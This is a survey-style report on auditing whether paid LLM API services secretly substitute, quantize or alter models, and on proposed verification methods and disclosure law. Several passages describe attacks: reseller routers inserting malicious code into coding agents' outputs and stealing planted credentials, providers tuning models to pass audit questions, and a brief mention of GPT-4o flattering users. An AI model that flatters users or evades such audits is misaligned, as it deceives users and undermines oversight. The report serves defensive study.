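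These methods reduce, but do not eliminate, the risk that a provider will recognize test questions. The rank test and API-TAIL use ordinary prompts and send each one once, and an auditor can generate new KBF questions in private. When Fang and colleagues rewrote their questions in everyday language, the method still caught all ten substitutions they tried. A provider can no longer rely on a fixed list of questions, but it could choose when to substitute a model based on the account, time of day or type of task. If a host substituted only during busy hours, an audit at night would find the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

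All of these tests also need a batch of answers. They can show that an endpoint probably served another model during the audit, but they cannot identify which model wrote a single earlier reply.

### Why closed models are harder to test

With an open-weight model, the auditor can download the weights and produce as many reference answers as needed. The rank test and API-TAIL depend on access to the weights because they use the reference model's own probabilities. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish the weights, so outsiders have to use the official endpoint as the reference.

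KBF and the test by Miao and colleagues work when the suspect is a reseller, and they need only text from the reseller and the official endpoint. KBF's most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about 67 cents after the questions had been prepared. Both methods assume that the official endpoint is genuine, so an auditor who suspects the developer has nothing independent to compare it with.

The auditor can still compare an official endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change, but the reference may not stay the same long enough for a useful comparison. OpenAI returns a code, "system_fingerprint", intended to identify the setup behind an answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) analyzed 69,600 observations of this code over two months for six model names and concluded that none of the names, including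 those of dated snapshots, referred to a sufficiently stable setup. A new code does not show that the answers got worse, because it may reflect only a harmless change in the serving software.

Comparing a model's current answers with its past ones also can't reveal a restriction that has been there from the start. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with its hidden limit, outsiders had no earlier, unrestricted answers from the model. Anthropic expected the limit to affect 0.03 percent of traffic, so an auditor who sent 10,000 ordinary prompts would have triggered it about three times.

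Some checks may not need a reference. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes such a check for the amount of reasoning a customer receives. When auditors test the identity of a closed model, though, the developer still has a large advantage. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider could adjust a new version until it gave the same answers as the old one to every question auditors were likely to ask.

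## Audits of commercial services

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether paid AI services behave as advertised. Most have examined companies that host open-weight models or resell closed ones.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and an older model, GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Half the numbers were prime, so guessing would score about 50 percent. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

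Many readers took an earlier version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model can behave differently without losing an ability. The earlier version had tested the models' ability to identify primes using only prime numbers. The bloggers tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". The earlier version had also counted code as a failure if the model added other text around it, without testing whether the code was correct.

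The drop remained when Chen and colleagues included composite numbers. The two sets of results are compatible because the bloggers left out numbers with a factor below 30, which excluded about 95 percent of the composite numbers in the tested range. The March snapshot could identify even numbers as composite, but in harder cases it tended to list possible factors without checking them.

Most of the drop came from GPT-4 no longer writing out its steps. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June. When the researchers did not ask for steps, the scores were closer, at 59.6 and 51.0 percent. A developer whose program relied on the written steps would have got worse results from the June snapshot, even if a different prompt could still have made the model reason. The study shows how much a new version can change, but because OpenAI offered the two snapshots as separate versions,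 it does not show that OpenAI secretly altered an existing one.

### Companies that host open-weight models

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the published weights. Eleven endpoints failed, while a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce an average of less than one failure by chance.

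All four Perplexity endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, but the team did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

An endpoint that fails the test may still be running the right model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than those from the original weights, possibly because it used a lower temperature, but its Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. A host can also pass after changing a model. Together passed even though it disclosed that it quantized models, which is consistent with the test's weakness at detecting 8-bit weights. A large difference does not always matter to customers. On coding tasks, the size of the difference explained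 only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy changes.

Honest hosts also vary in their settings. *API-TAIL*, by the company TokenRhythm, lists 10 endpoints for Qwen and Gemma models that served 4-bit weights, openly added a system prompt or ignored the temperature the customer requested. Even a model developer's own endpoint penalized the model for repeating words.

Some developers of open-weight models check the hosts themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes a tool called K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to outside hosts. It compares how often the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, and whether the calls have the required format. A failure indicates a practical problem but not necessarily fraud, because a host with the correct weights can fail if its software handles tool calls badly. Moonshot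 knows how its model should behave, but it also competes with these hosts for customers. As the repetition penalty shows, a developer's own service can also differ from the weights it publishes.

### Unofficial resellers

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to their models in every country, and their prices are high for many students and researchers. Unofficial services resell access to people who face these barriers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a service a "shadow API" only if it bypasses regional restrictions, sells access through its own credentials and does not document where it sends requests.

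The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. They identified 92 projects that called language models through a programming interface, and 21 of these, or 23 percent, used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for these APIs' addresses and found 17 such services in all, which 187 research papers had used. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four have since shut down.

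Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three services using LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a few chosen questions. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers most resembled those of a model other than the advertised one.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
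| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |

Some of these results do not look like attempts to save money. Four endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised. Another matched an older version of DeepSeek-Chat, a name DeepSeek has reused for successive versions.

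The GPT-5 matches are doubtful too. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, these two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below OpenAI's own service. GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, is very unlikely to score that high. LLMmap picks the closest match among its reference models, even when none is close, so the sellers may have been running some other model, or GPT-5 with unusual settings.

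Substitution is more likely when a service also performs like the model its answers resemble. One service's DeepSeek-Reasoner, which is supposed to reason before it answers, resembled the non-reasoning DeepSeek-Chat and scored 39 points lower on AIME than the official model. Another service charged 9 percent more than the official price for GPT-4o mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Even these results do not show that the sellers meant to deceive customers, since their suppliers may have made the switch.

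An endpoint can also match the right model and still give much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions averaged 37 percent, compared with 84 percent at Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three services scored almost the same, so they may instead have shared a supplier or a technical fault.

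The number of false alarms among the 11 mismatches is uncertain. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 percent of the time when the researchers tested it on endpoints they had set up themselves. At that rate, it would flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. But when Fang and colleagues adapted LLMmap for their own comparison, it flagged 5 of 16 genuine models. At that rate, it would flag an average of seven or eight out of 24.

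### Gateways, bills and cheap tiers

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten gateways, which sell access to several developers' models through one account. They trained a classifier on answers from the official services and collected 275 answers per model from each gateway. The classifier recognized 97 percent of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 percent. Legitimate differences in settings can also lower the share, so a share of 13 percent does not mean that 13 percent of the requests went to GPT-5.

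The researchers also tested whether gateways kept the whole conversation. In a 25-turn chat, they gave the model an identity and a user's preference, changed the preference partway through, and checked three times whether the model remembered. Across five such chats, OpenAI's own GPT-4o passed all 15 checks. One gateway's version passed six, perhaps because the gateway had dropped earlier messages or used a weaker model.

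Eight of the ten gateways charged the right amount for GPT-4o, given their published prices and reported token counts. One overcharged by 8 percent and another by 63 percent. The classifier recognized at least 90 percent of the answers from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 at the gateway that overcharged by 63 percent, so it was probably supplying the right models but charging too much for them.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms by asking about obscure facts. Seven failed, although two were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were for Claude models and one was for GLM-4.7. All 13 endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on four of five platforms. It was the most expensive of the models, so a reseller could save the most by replacing it.

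Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a lower and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy across their 24 endpoints, but their sample was small and mixed eight models from three sellers. Comparing two prices for the same model on the same platform is a better test, and it suggests the cheapest offers are riskier.

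### Theft and altered code

A reseller can read everything that passes through its servers and change the answers. This is especially dangerous with AI agents, which can run commands on a user's computer. For example, if a coding agent tries to install a software library, a dishonest reseller can replace the library's name with that of a malicious one.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free services that pass requests on to language models. One paid and eight free services inserted malicious code. Seventeen accessed cloud-computing credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency from a wallet they controlled. Two attacked only under certain conditions, which makes them harder to detect.

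About 2 percent of the services inserted code. This is far below the share of endpoints that failed the identity tests, but inserted code can harm a victim much more. An identity test could easily miss the attack because the genuine model may have written the rest of the answer.

Honest services can expose their users as well. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured services as decoys and found 99 credentials in the traffic from 440 Codex sessions. They also saw 401 sessions running in a mode that lets an agent act without asking for approval.

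### Effects on published research

The results in the 187 papers that used shadow APIs may still be correct. Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 services, and some endpoints at those three behaved like the official ones. But readers of a paper that reports results for "GPT-5" cannot tell whether the results came from another model.

Such errors can make a model look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues used a known technique to try to get harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Google's own service scored 0.90, while the three shadow APIs scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used one of them would have underestimated how well the technique worked against Google's model.

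Zhang and colleagues do not treat using these services as misconduct in itself, because many researchers cannot buy official access. They recommend that researchers test an endpoint before and during a study, report its address and the dates of use, and publish the raw answers. Research that uses legitimate hosts faces a milder version of the problem. Gao and colleagues point out that HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, tests models through outside hosts, so a host's quantization could lower a model's published score.

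### Monitoring for silent changes

An endpoint may change after it passes an audit. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months. They sent the same short prompt each time and compared the log probabilities for the first token of the answer.

Six of the companies ran 147 of these endpoints. The researchers detected 36 changes in those endpoints over a combined 31 years of tracking, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The rate was 0.8 per year at Chutes and 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes occur at random at the average rate for the six companies, a three-month study that uses one such endpoint has about a 25 percent chance of encountering a change.

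The method can detect a single step of further training, but it also responds to changes that may be harmless, such as new chips or serving software. Monitoring one endpoint costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so a university or consumer group could monitor thousands. The main obstacle is that the method needs log probabilities, which only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned.

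Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method for detecting model changes that needs only text. They look for prompts to which a model gives two different first words about equally often, even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change to the model can make it always give the same word. They easily found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested, which came from 34 companies.

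### Why the failure rates differ

| Audit | What the researchers tested | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Hosts of open-weight Llama models, summer 2024 | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three shadow APIs, late 2025 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | Six reseller platforms, 2026 | 7 of 28 (25%) |

*Forty Questions* found a much lower mismatch rate, about 4 percent. The rates differ partly because the markets differ. A company that hosts open-weight models already has the genuine weights and can save money by quantizing them, while a reseller of a closed model has to pay for every genuine answer. None of the researchers sampled sellers at random, so these percentages describe only the services they chose.

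The tests also measure different things. Gao and colleagues looked for any difference in the answers, while Fang and colleagues designed their test to ignore ordinary differences in settings. The choice of questions affects the results too. When Zhang and colleagues ran Gao's test on their 24 endpoints, 11 failed with mathematics problems and 16 with science questions.

The choice of pass mark can change the result just as much. Lin and colleagues reported the share of answers that their classifier recognized, but they did not set a pass mark. For GPT-4o, three of the ten gateways would fail at a pass mark of 80 percent and six at 90 percent.

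These percentages do not measure fraud. A seller commits fraud if it knowingly sells one model as another, and the most likely cases are the few reseller endpoints that resembled a cheaper model and also performed much worse. Some of the failures among Llama hosts are more likely due to quantization used to save money, which is deceptive if the host promises full precision. A host that adds a system prompt or a repetition penalty may be trying to improve the answers, but a customer who needs the original model's behavior would still want to know.

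### What the audits say about the large labs

The reseller audits could not have caught OpenAI, Google or Anthropic substituting a model, because the researchers used these companies' own services as the reference. The labs also have different incentives from resellers. A reseller that substitutes another model avoids paying OpenAI for the answer, while OpenAI would save only the difference in running costs between two of its own models.

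The findings about hosts are more relevant to the labs, which also run models on different chips and update their serving software. Anthropic's fault reports show that such differences can make answers worse without anyone intending it.

Monitoring is the easiest of these methods to apply to a lab. Chauvin and colleagues recorded the log probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025 and found that they fluctuated around a steady average. This evidence is reassuring, but it covers only one model over a short period.

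All these audits were run through programming interfaces, not in the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps. App users are more exposed to automatic routing, hidden instructions and small context windows, so an audit that found no problems with GPT-5 through the programming interface would not show which model answers a question typed into ChatGPT.

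## Technical proof of which model ran

Outside tests need many answers and cannot identify which model produced a particular answer. A provider could instead supply evidence by running the model on hardware that certifies what is loaded, attaching a mathematical proof to each answer, or letting a checker repeat some of the model's calculations.

All three methods use hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model therefore have different hashes, even though their outputs are so similar that statistical tests can seldom distinguish them.

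### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operator's own. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how AI services use such environments. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded into the isolated part, called a measurement, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This produces a signed certificate called an attestation. If the source code is public, outsiders can build the program and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation.

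Weights often reach the machine after the software has started. In that case, the certificate covers them only if the measured software refuses to load weights with the wrong hash. According to the survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), Tinfoil's Modelwrap works this way.

Suppose a translation agency buys access to the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B through a reseller. The weights are public, so the agency can compute their hash, 9c41…. The host has published serving software that accepts only weights with this hash, and the measurement of that software is e07b…. A request then goes as follows:

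1. The agency's program sends the host's machine a random number, so that the host cannot reuse an old certificate.
2. The chip signs a certificate containing the random number, the measurement e07b… and an encryption key that the machine has just created inside the isolated part.
3. The program checks the signature against the chipmaker's public key, and checks that the random number and the measurement are the expected ones.
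4. The program encrypts the text to be translated with the machine's key. The reseller passes it on but cannot read it.
5. The machine decrypts the text, runs the model and returns the translation over the same protected connection.

If the host tried to load an 8-bit version, the software would not load it. If the host changed the software to accept the 8-bit version, the measurement would no longer be e07b…, and the agency's program would stop before sending anything. The agency therefore has evidence about this one translation.

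The agency still has to trust the chipmaker. *FlashProve-Next* lists the chipmaker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks as things that must be trusted. These attacks infer secrets from clues such as timing. The agency also relies on someone competent having read the source code, because a certificate identifies the program but doesn't show that it does what it is supposed to do.

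Secure hardware slows a model down only slightly. Cai and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B on one H100 graphics chip in 2025. With one request at a time, secure hardware reduced the speed from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15 percent. With 64 requests at once, it reduced the speed by 3 percent, although the wait for the first token rose 16 percent, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes the slowdown to extra copying of data between protected and unprotected memory, which matters less as batches and inputs grow.

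Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips of 1 to 3 percent with a correct configuration and 30 to 40 percent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service, so the lower figure is probably close to the best case.

Companies already sell secure hardware for AI, mostly as a privacy feature. Miller names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice among the smaller providers. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), Cohere added secure hardware to Model Vault in September 2026 and said it would publish the serving software for auditors to examine. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing its version with a few business customers in November. A customer who wants proof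 of the model's identity should ask whether the certificate covers the weights, because a service can keep prompts private while running any model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, Com(W), which nobody can use to read the weights and which prevents the provider from exchanging them later. For each prompt x, the provider returns an answer y and a proof. The user's software checks the proof against the model's public architecture, x, y and Com(W). The user needs no special hardware and has to trust only the cryptography and the checking program.

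The proof can be much smaller than the calculation because the provider expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials, and the user's software tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If a false calculation produces two different polynomials of degree 1,000, and the software picks one of about 2¹²⁴ possible points, the chance that they agree at that point is below 1 in 10³⁴. In practice, the software derives the points from a hash of the proof so far, so the provider can't choose points that would hide an error. Random masks added to the proof hide the model's weights.

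Proving a calculation takes far longer than doing it. The table compares three systems from November 2026.

| System | Model | Proving time compared with running the model | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters) | 70 to 95 times | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | About 103 times | 8 MB | Designed to, but the security proof is incomplete |

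Anthropic developed FlashProve and released it as open source. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents such proofs as a way to catch a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the answer on its way to the user. The overhead in the table comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes the release as "intermediate progress".

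*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, sets out limits that fit that description. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the most likely one to follow a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes as complete.

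Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped. It proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditing open-weight models.

FlashProve and Sable prove an exact calculation with whole numbers, so they also require the provider to run a different version of the model. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies from machine to machine. Customers would get proof that the whole-number version had answered, and that version is slightly worse than the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions and scored 1.4 points lower on the MMLU exam.

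*FlashProve-Next* avoids this by leaving the ordinary calculation unchanged and checking random pieces of it, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent means checking 2,073 pieces instead of 315, and proving takes about 6.6 times as much work.

A provider could save money by proving only some replies. If each proof took as much computing as Sable's, proving a random 1 percent of replies would add 41 to 50 percent to the computing needed to run the model. The provider would have to commit to every reply before learning which ones it must prove, or it could cheat on the others. Even then, a valid proof would not show that the committed model was a good one. As *Hollow-LLM Attack* points out, secret weights in a large public architecture can make much of the calculation trivial.

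Commercial use has barely begun. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes Attestable, which launched an early test version in August 2026 but published nothing that would let outsiders reproduce its speed figures.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

A checker who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the results, but they rarely match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips change the order depending on how many other requests they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to the same request, sent 1,000 times at temperature zero.

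A 2025 method called TOPLOC compares traces of the model's calculation instead of its text. For every 32 tokens, the provider stores 258 bytes describing the largest activations in the model's last layer, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and tests whether the activations are close enough to the provider's record. Reading a finished answer this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

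Researchers disagree about how sensitive TOPLOC is. *TensorCommitments* (2026) says TOPLOC detects changes of model, prompt or precision, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it misses small changes such as quantization because it uses a single threshold for all models.

A host can also produce a matching trace without using the expensive model to write the answer. It can write the answer with a cheap model, pass the text once through the expensive model, and keep the trace from that second step. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls such traces proofs of "reconstructability" because they show that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

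Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by fixing the randomness in advance. The provider and the checker share a seed, a number that determines every random draw. To pick a token, the server adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to the model's score ℓᵢ for each candidate and takes the highest total. The checker repeats this and calculates

δ = max(ℓᵢ + Tgᵢ) − (ℓ_c + Tg_c),

where c is the token that the provider returned. Suppose T is 1, the scores are 2.0 for "blue" and 1.8 for "green", and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so an honest provider returns "green" and δ is 0. If the provider returns "blue", δ is 0.2. Rounding can reverse a near tie, but δ is then tiny. The checker averages δ over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is higher than honest machines produce.

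In tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to separate 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly. A second version, which compares compressed activations, needed two tokens but doesn't check the sampling. The seed method worked less well when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0 and the provider and checker used different chips.

The seed method requires no extra computation from the provider, and the checker runs one pass through the model for each request it checks. If a provider cheats on 1 percent of requests and every check works, checking 300 randomly chosen requests gives a 95 percent chance of catching the provider at least once.

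Users can already check hosts of open-weight models in this way by sending requests at temperature zero, which needs no seed. With a closed model, the developer has to give the weights to a checker that both it and the users trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes doing the rerun inside secure hardware, which would let users check a closed model without obtaining its weights but would again require them to trust the chipmaker.

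Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed to check closed models. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of the model, commits to the scores behind each token, and proves its calculation only for randomly chosen requests. The scores take up about 1 kilobyte per token. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the whole calculation and then reveals a few random paths through it. For Llama-2-7B the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, needed 388 seconds to prove the same model's calculation. The faster method reveals some of the weights, and it relies on an assumption about how much activations differ between models, so it gives weaker assurance than a cryptographic guarantee.

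Karvonen and colleagues released their code for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, but recomputation still seems to be a research tool rather than something customers can buy.

### What a hash of the weights leaves out

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they would have the same weight hash, although Anthropic gave them very different safeguards. A certificate that covered only the weight file would also have been valid for answers weakened by Fable 5's hidden limit, because none of the three methods that Anthropic named changes the original weights.

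The same is true of the business owner whose app dropped the last eight pages of her contract. The right model could have answered on a certified machine after receiving only the first 31 pages. If the user knows which weight hash to expect, the hash can show that a router picked another model, but not why. It also cannot show that a filter blocked the first answer.

Secure hardware can cover these steps if the software that performs them runs inside the measured part and must load particular rules and prompts. *FlashProve-Next* uses a single commitment for the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It does not cover separate filters, summaries of the model's reasoning, or compaction unless the provider also commits to the models that do this work.

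### A signed record of each answer

A provider could attach a short record to every answer. For the contract question, it might contain:

- **Model:** requested 9c41…, answered by 9c41…, no fallback
- **System prompt:** commitment 5d20…
- **Settings:** temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort
- **Input:** 25,000 tokens of the file received, the first 20,000 given to the model
- **Filters:** version 12, nothing flagged
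- **Request and answer:** a hash of each, the time, and a random number from the user's app

The provider signs the record with a secret key, and the app checks it with the matching public key. The app could use the fourth line to warn the owner that the model had not read the last 5,000 tokens.

*FlashProve-Next* objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. A dishonest provider could sign a record falsely stating that the model had received all 25,000 tokens. The signature would still help in a dispute, because the provider could not later deny having signed the record, and a contradictory server log would be strong evidence against the provider. The record is much stronger evidence if the signing key exists only inside a measured machine. The provider would then have to change the recording software to falsify a record, and that would change the measurement.

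Records also need to last. Miller describes public logs that keep certificates and code changes, so people can later look up what was running on a given day.

### Committing to a private prompt

A deployer that wants to keep its system prompt secret can publish a commitment to it:

c = H(r, s),

where H is a hash function, s is the prompt and r is a long random number that the deployer keeps secret. The random number prevents guessing. Suppose the airline from the earlier example published a plain hash of its prompt, and a customer knew everything in the prompt except the refund limit. The customer could hash one version with a limit of $100, another with $150 and another with $200 until one matched. Without r, the customer cannot test these guesses.

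Each signed record would include c. If a passenger later complained that the chatbot had misled her, the airline could give r and s to an auditor, who would recompute c and compare it with the value in her record. The airline could not substitute a more respectable prompt, because it would give a different value. Until the airline disclosed r and s, passengers would learn only whether the prompt had changed between two answers.

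The software should commit separately to the parts that differ between users, such as names, dates and memories. Otherwise each user would have a different value of c, and users could not compare values to tell whether they had received the same instructions.

A company that publishes its prompt doesn't need the random number. If each of Grok's replies in July 2025 had carried a trustworthy hash of the fixed instructions in use, anyone could have seen that those instructions didn't match the text in xAI's public repository, though the hash wouldn't have shown which line was different.

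### The case for secure hardware and the objections

Cai and colleagues first described secure hardware as a promising path that depended on providers adopting it. In a later abstract, they recommend it as a "practical and robust solution" with a modest effect on performance. The measurements support them on computing overhead, since a provider could certify every answer with a few percent more computing, while proving every answer would take at least 40 times as much. The case for secure hardware is strongest for hosts and resellers of open-weight models, because their customers can compute the expected hash themselves, and a certificate would expose the quantized and partly substituted models that text-based tests often miss.

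According to *FlashProve-Next*, the certificates available for graphics chips do not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic was running Claude on three families of chips in 2025, including TPUs, so it could not have certified all its answers with them.

Physical attacks are a more serious objection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers designed these environments to resist hostile software, and gave up some protection against physical tampering to keep them fast. noze notes that NVIDIA's paper on the H100 excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". This matters to a customer who suspects substitution, because the suspect is the company that controls the machines, whereas a customer worried about privacy may mainly fear hackers or curious employees. A reseller that saves a few cents per request probably has little reason to attack its own chips.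 A large company with more to hide could afford such an attack, so it would be safer for an independent data center to hold the machines.

Secure hardware doesn't guarantee that the whole service is secure. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. Miller reports that OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which offers inference only on secure hardware. This doesn't show that anyone broke into the protected machines, because text can also leak before it reaches them or after the answer leaves.

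Frequent updates make certificates harder to use. If a provider changes its serving software twice a week, customers get about 100 new measurements a year. Few could review each version, so most would let their software accept anything in the provider's public log. The certificate would then show only that the provider had run one of its published versions, though this would still prevent it from secretly running a special version for one customer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that certificates depend on open-source serving software and a reliable way to distribute hashes. A developer that keeps its code private might let auditors read it instead, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

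With closed weights, outsiders cannot compute the expected hash, so they have to trust the developer that the hash 9c41… identifies the model it advertises. They can still check that the model is the same as last month's, or the same as the one an outside laboratory tested, if the laboratory recorded the hash and the rest of the configuration.

Even a perfect certificate does not show that a model is good or safe. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025 would have had a valid certificate, because it was the model OpenAI meant to serve. The Claude servers that sometimes discarded the most likely token later that year would also have had valid certificates if Anthropic had published a measurement of the faulty software. Users could have learned from the certificates when the weights or software changed, but someone would still have had to test the answers to see that they had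 got worse.

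## What law, contracts and company rules require to be disclosed

Providers could attach a signed record to every answer, but they have no general duty to do so. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring an AI service to tell users which model produced an answer, what instructions it followed or how much of their text it processed. Existing duties come from AI laws written mainly for other purposes and from older laws against misleading customers about any product.

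### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed some of its requirements.

Under the Act, a bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model and offers it under the bank's own name is the "provider" of an AI system. A "deployer" is an organization that uses a system in its work, such as an employer that screens job applications with software it bought. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, has separate duties.

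Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that offer chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the required information as the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party, so this duty does not require companies to disclose which model is answering.

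The text of Article 50 gives little support to the broader reading that users must be told which model answered. One argument for that reading is the article's purpose, which the Commission describes as helping people make informed decisions about a system's answers and trust them only as far as they should. Knowing that a weaker model has answered would help with that. Another is that a chatbot must disclose what it is when someone asks about "its nature", which could seem to include the question "Which model are you?" But the Commission considers a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" insufficient on its own, because people may not understand from it that they are talking to a machine. This suggests that the Commission was not thinking about model names. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

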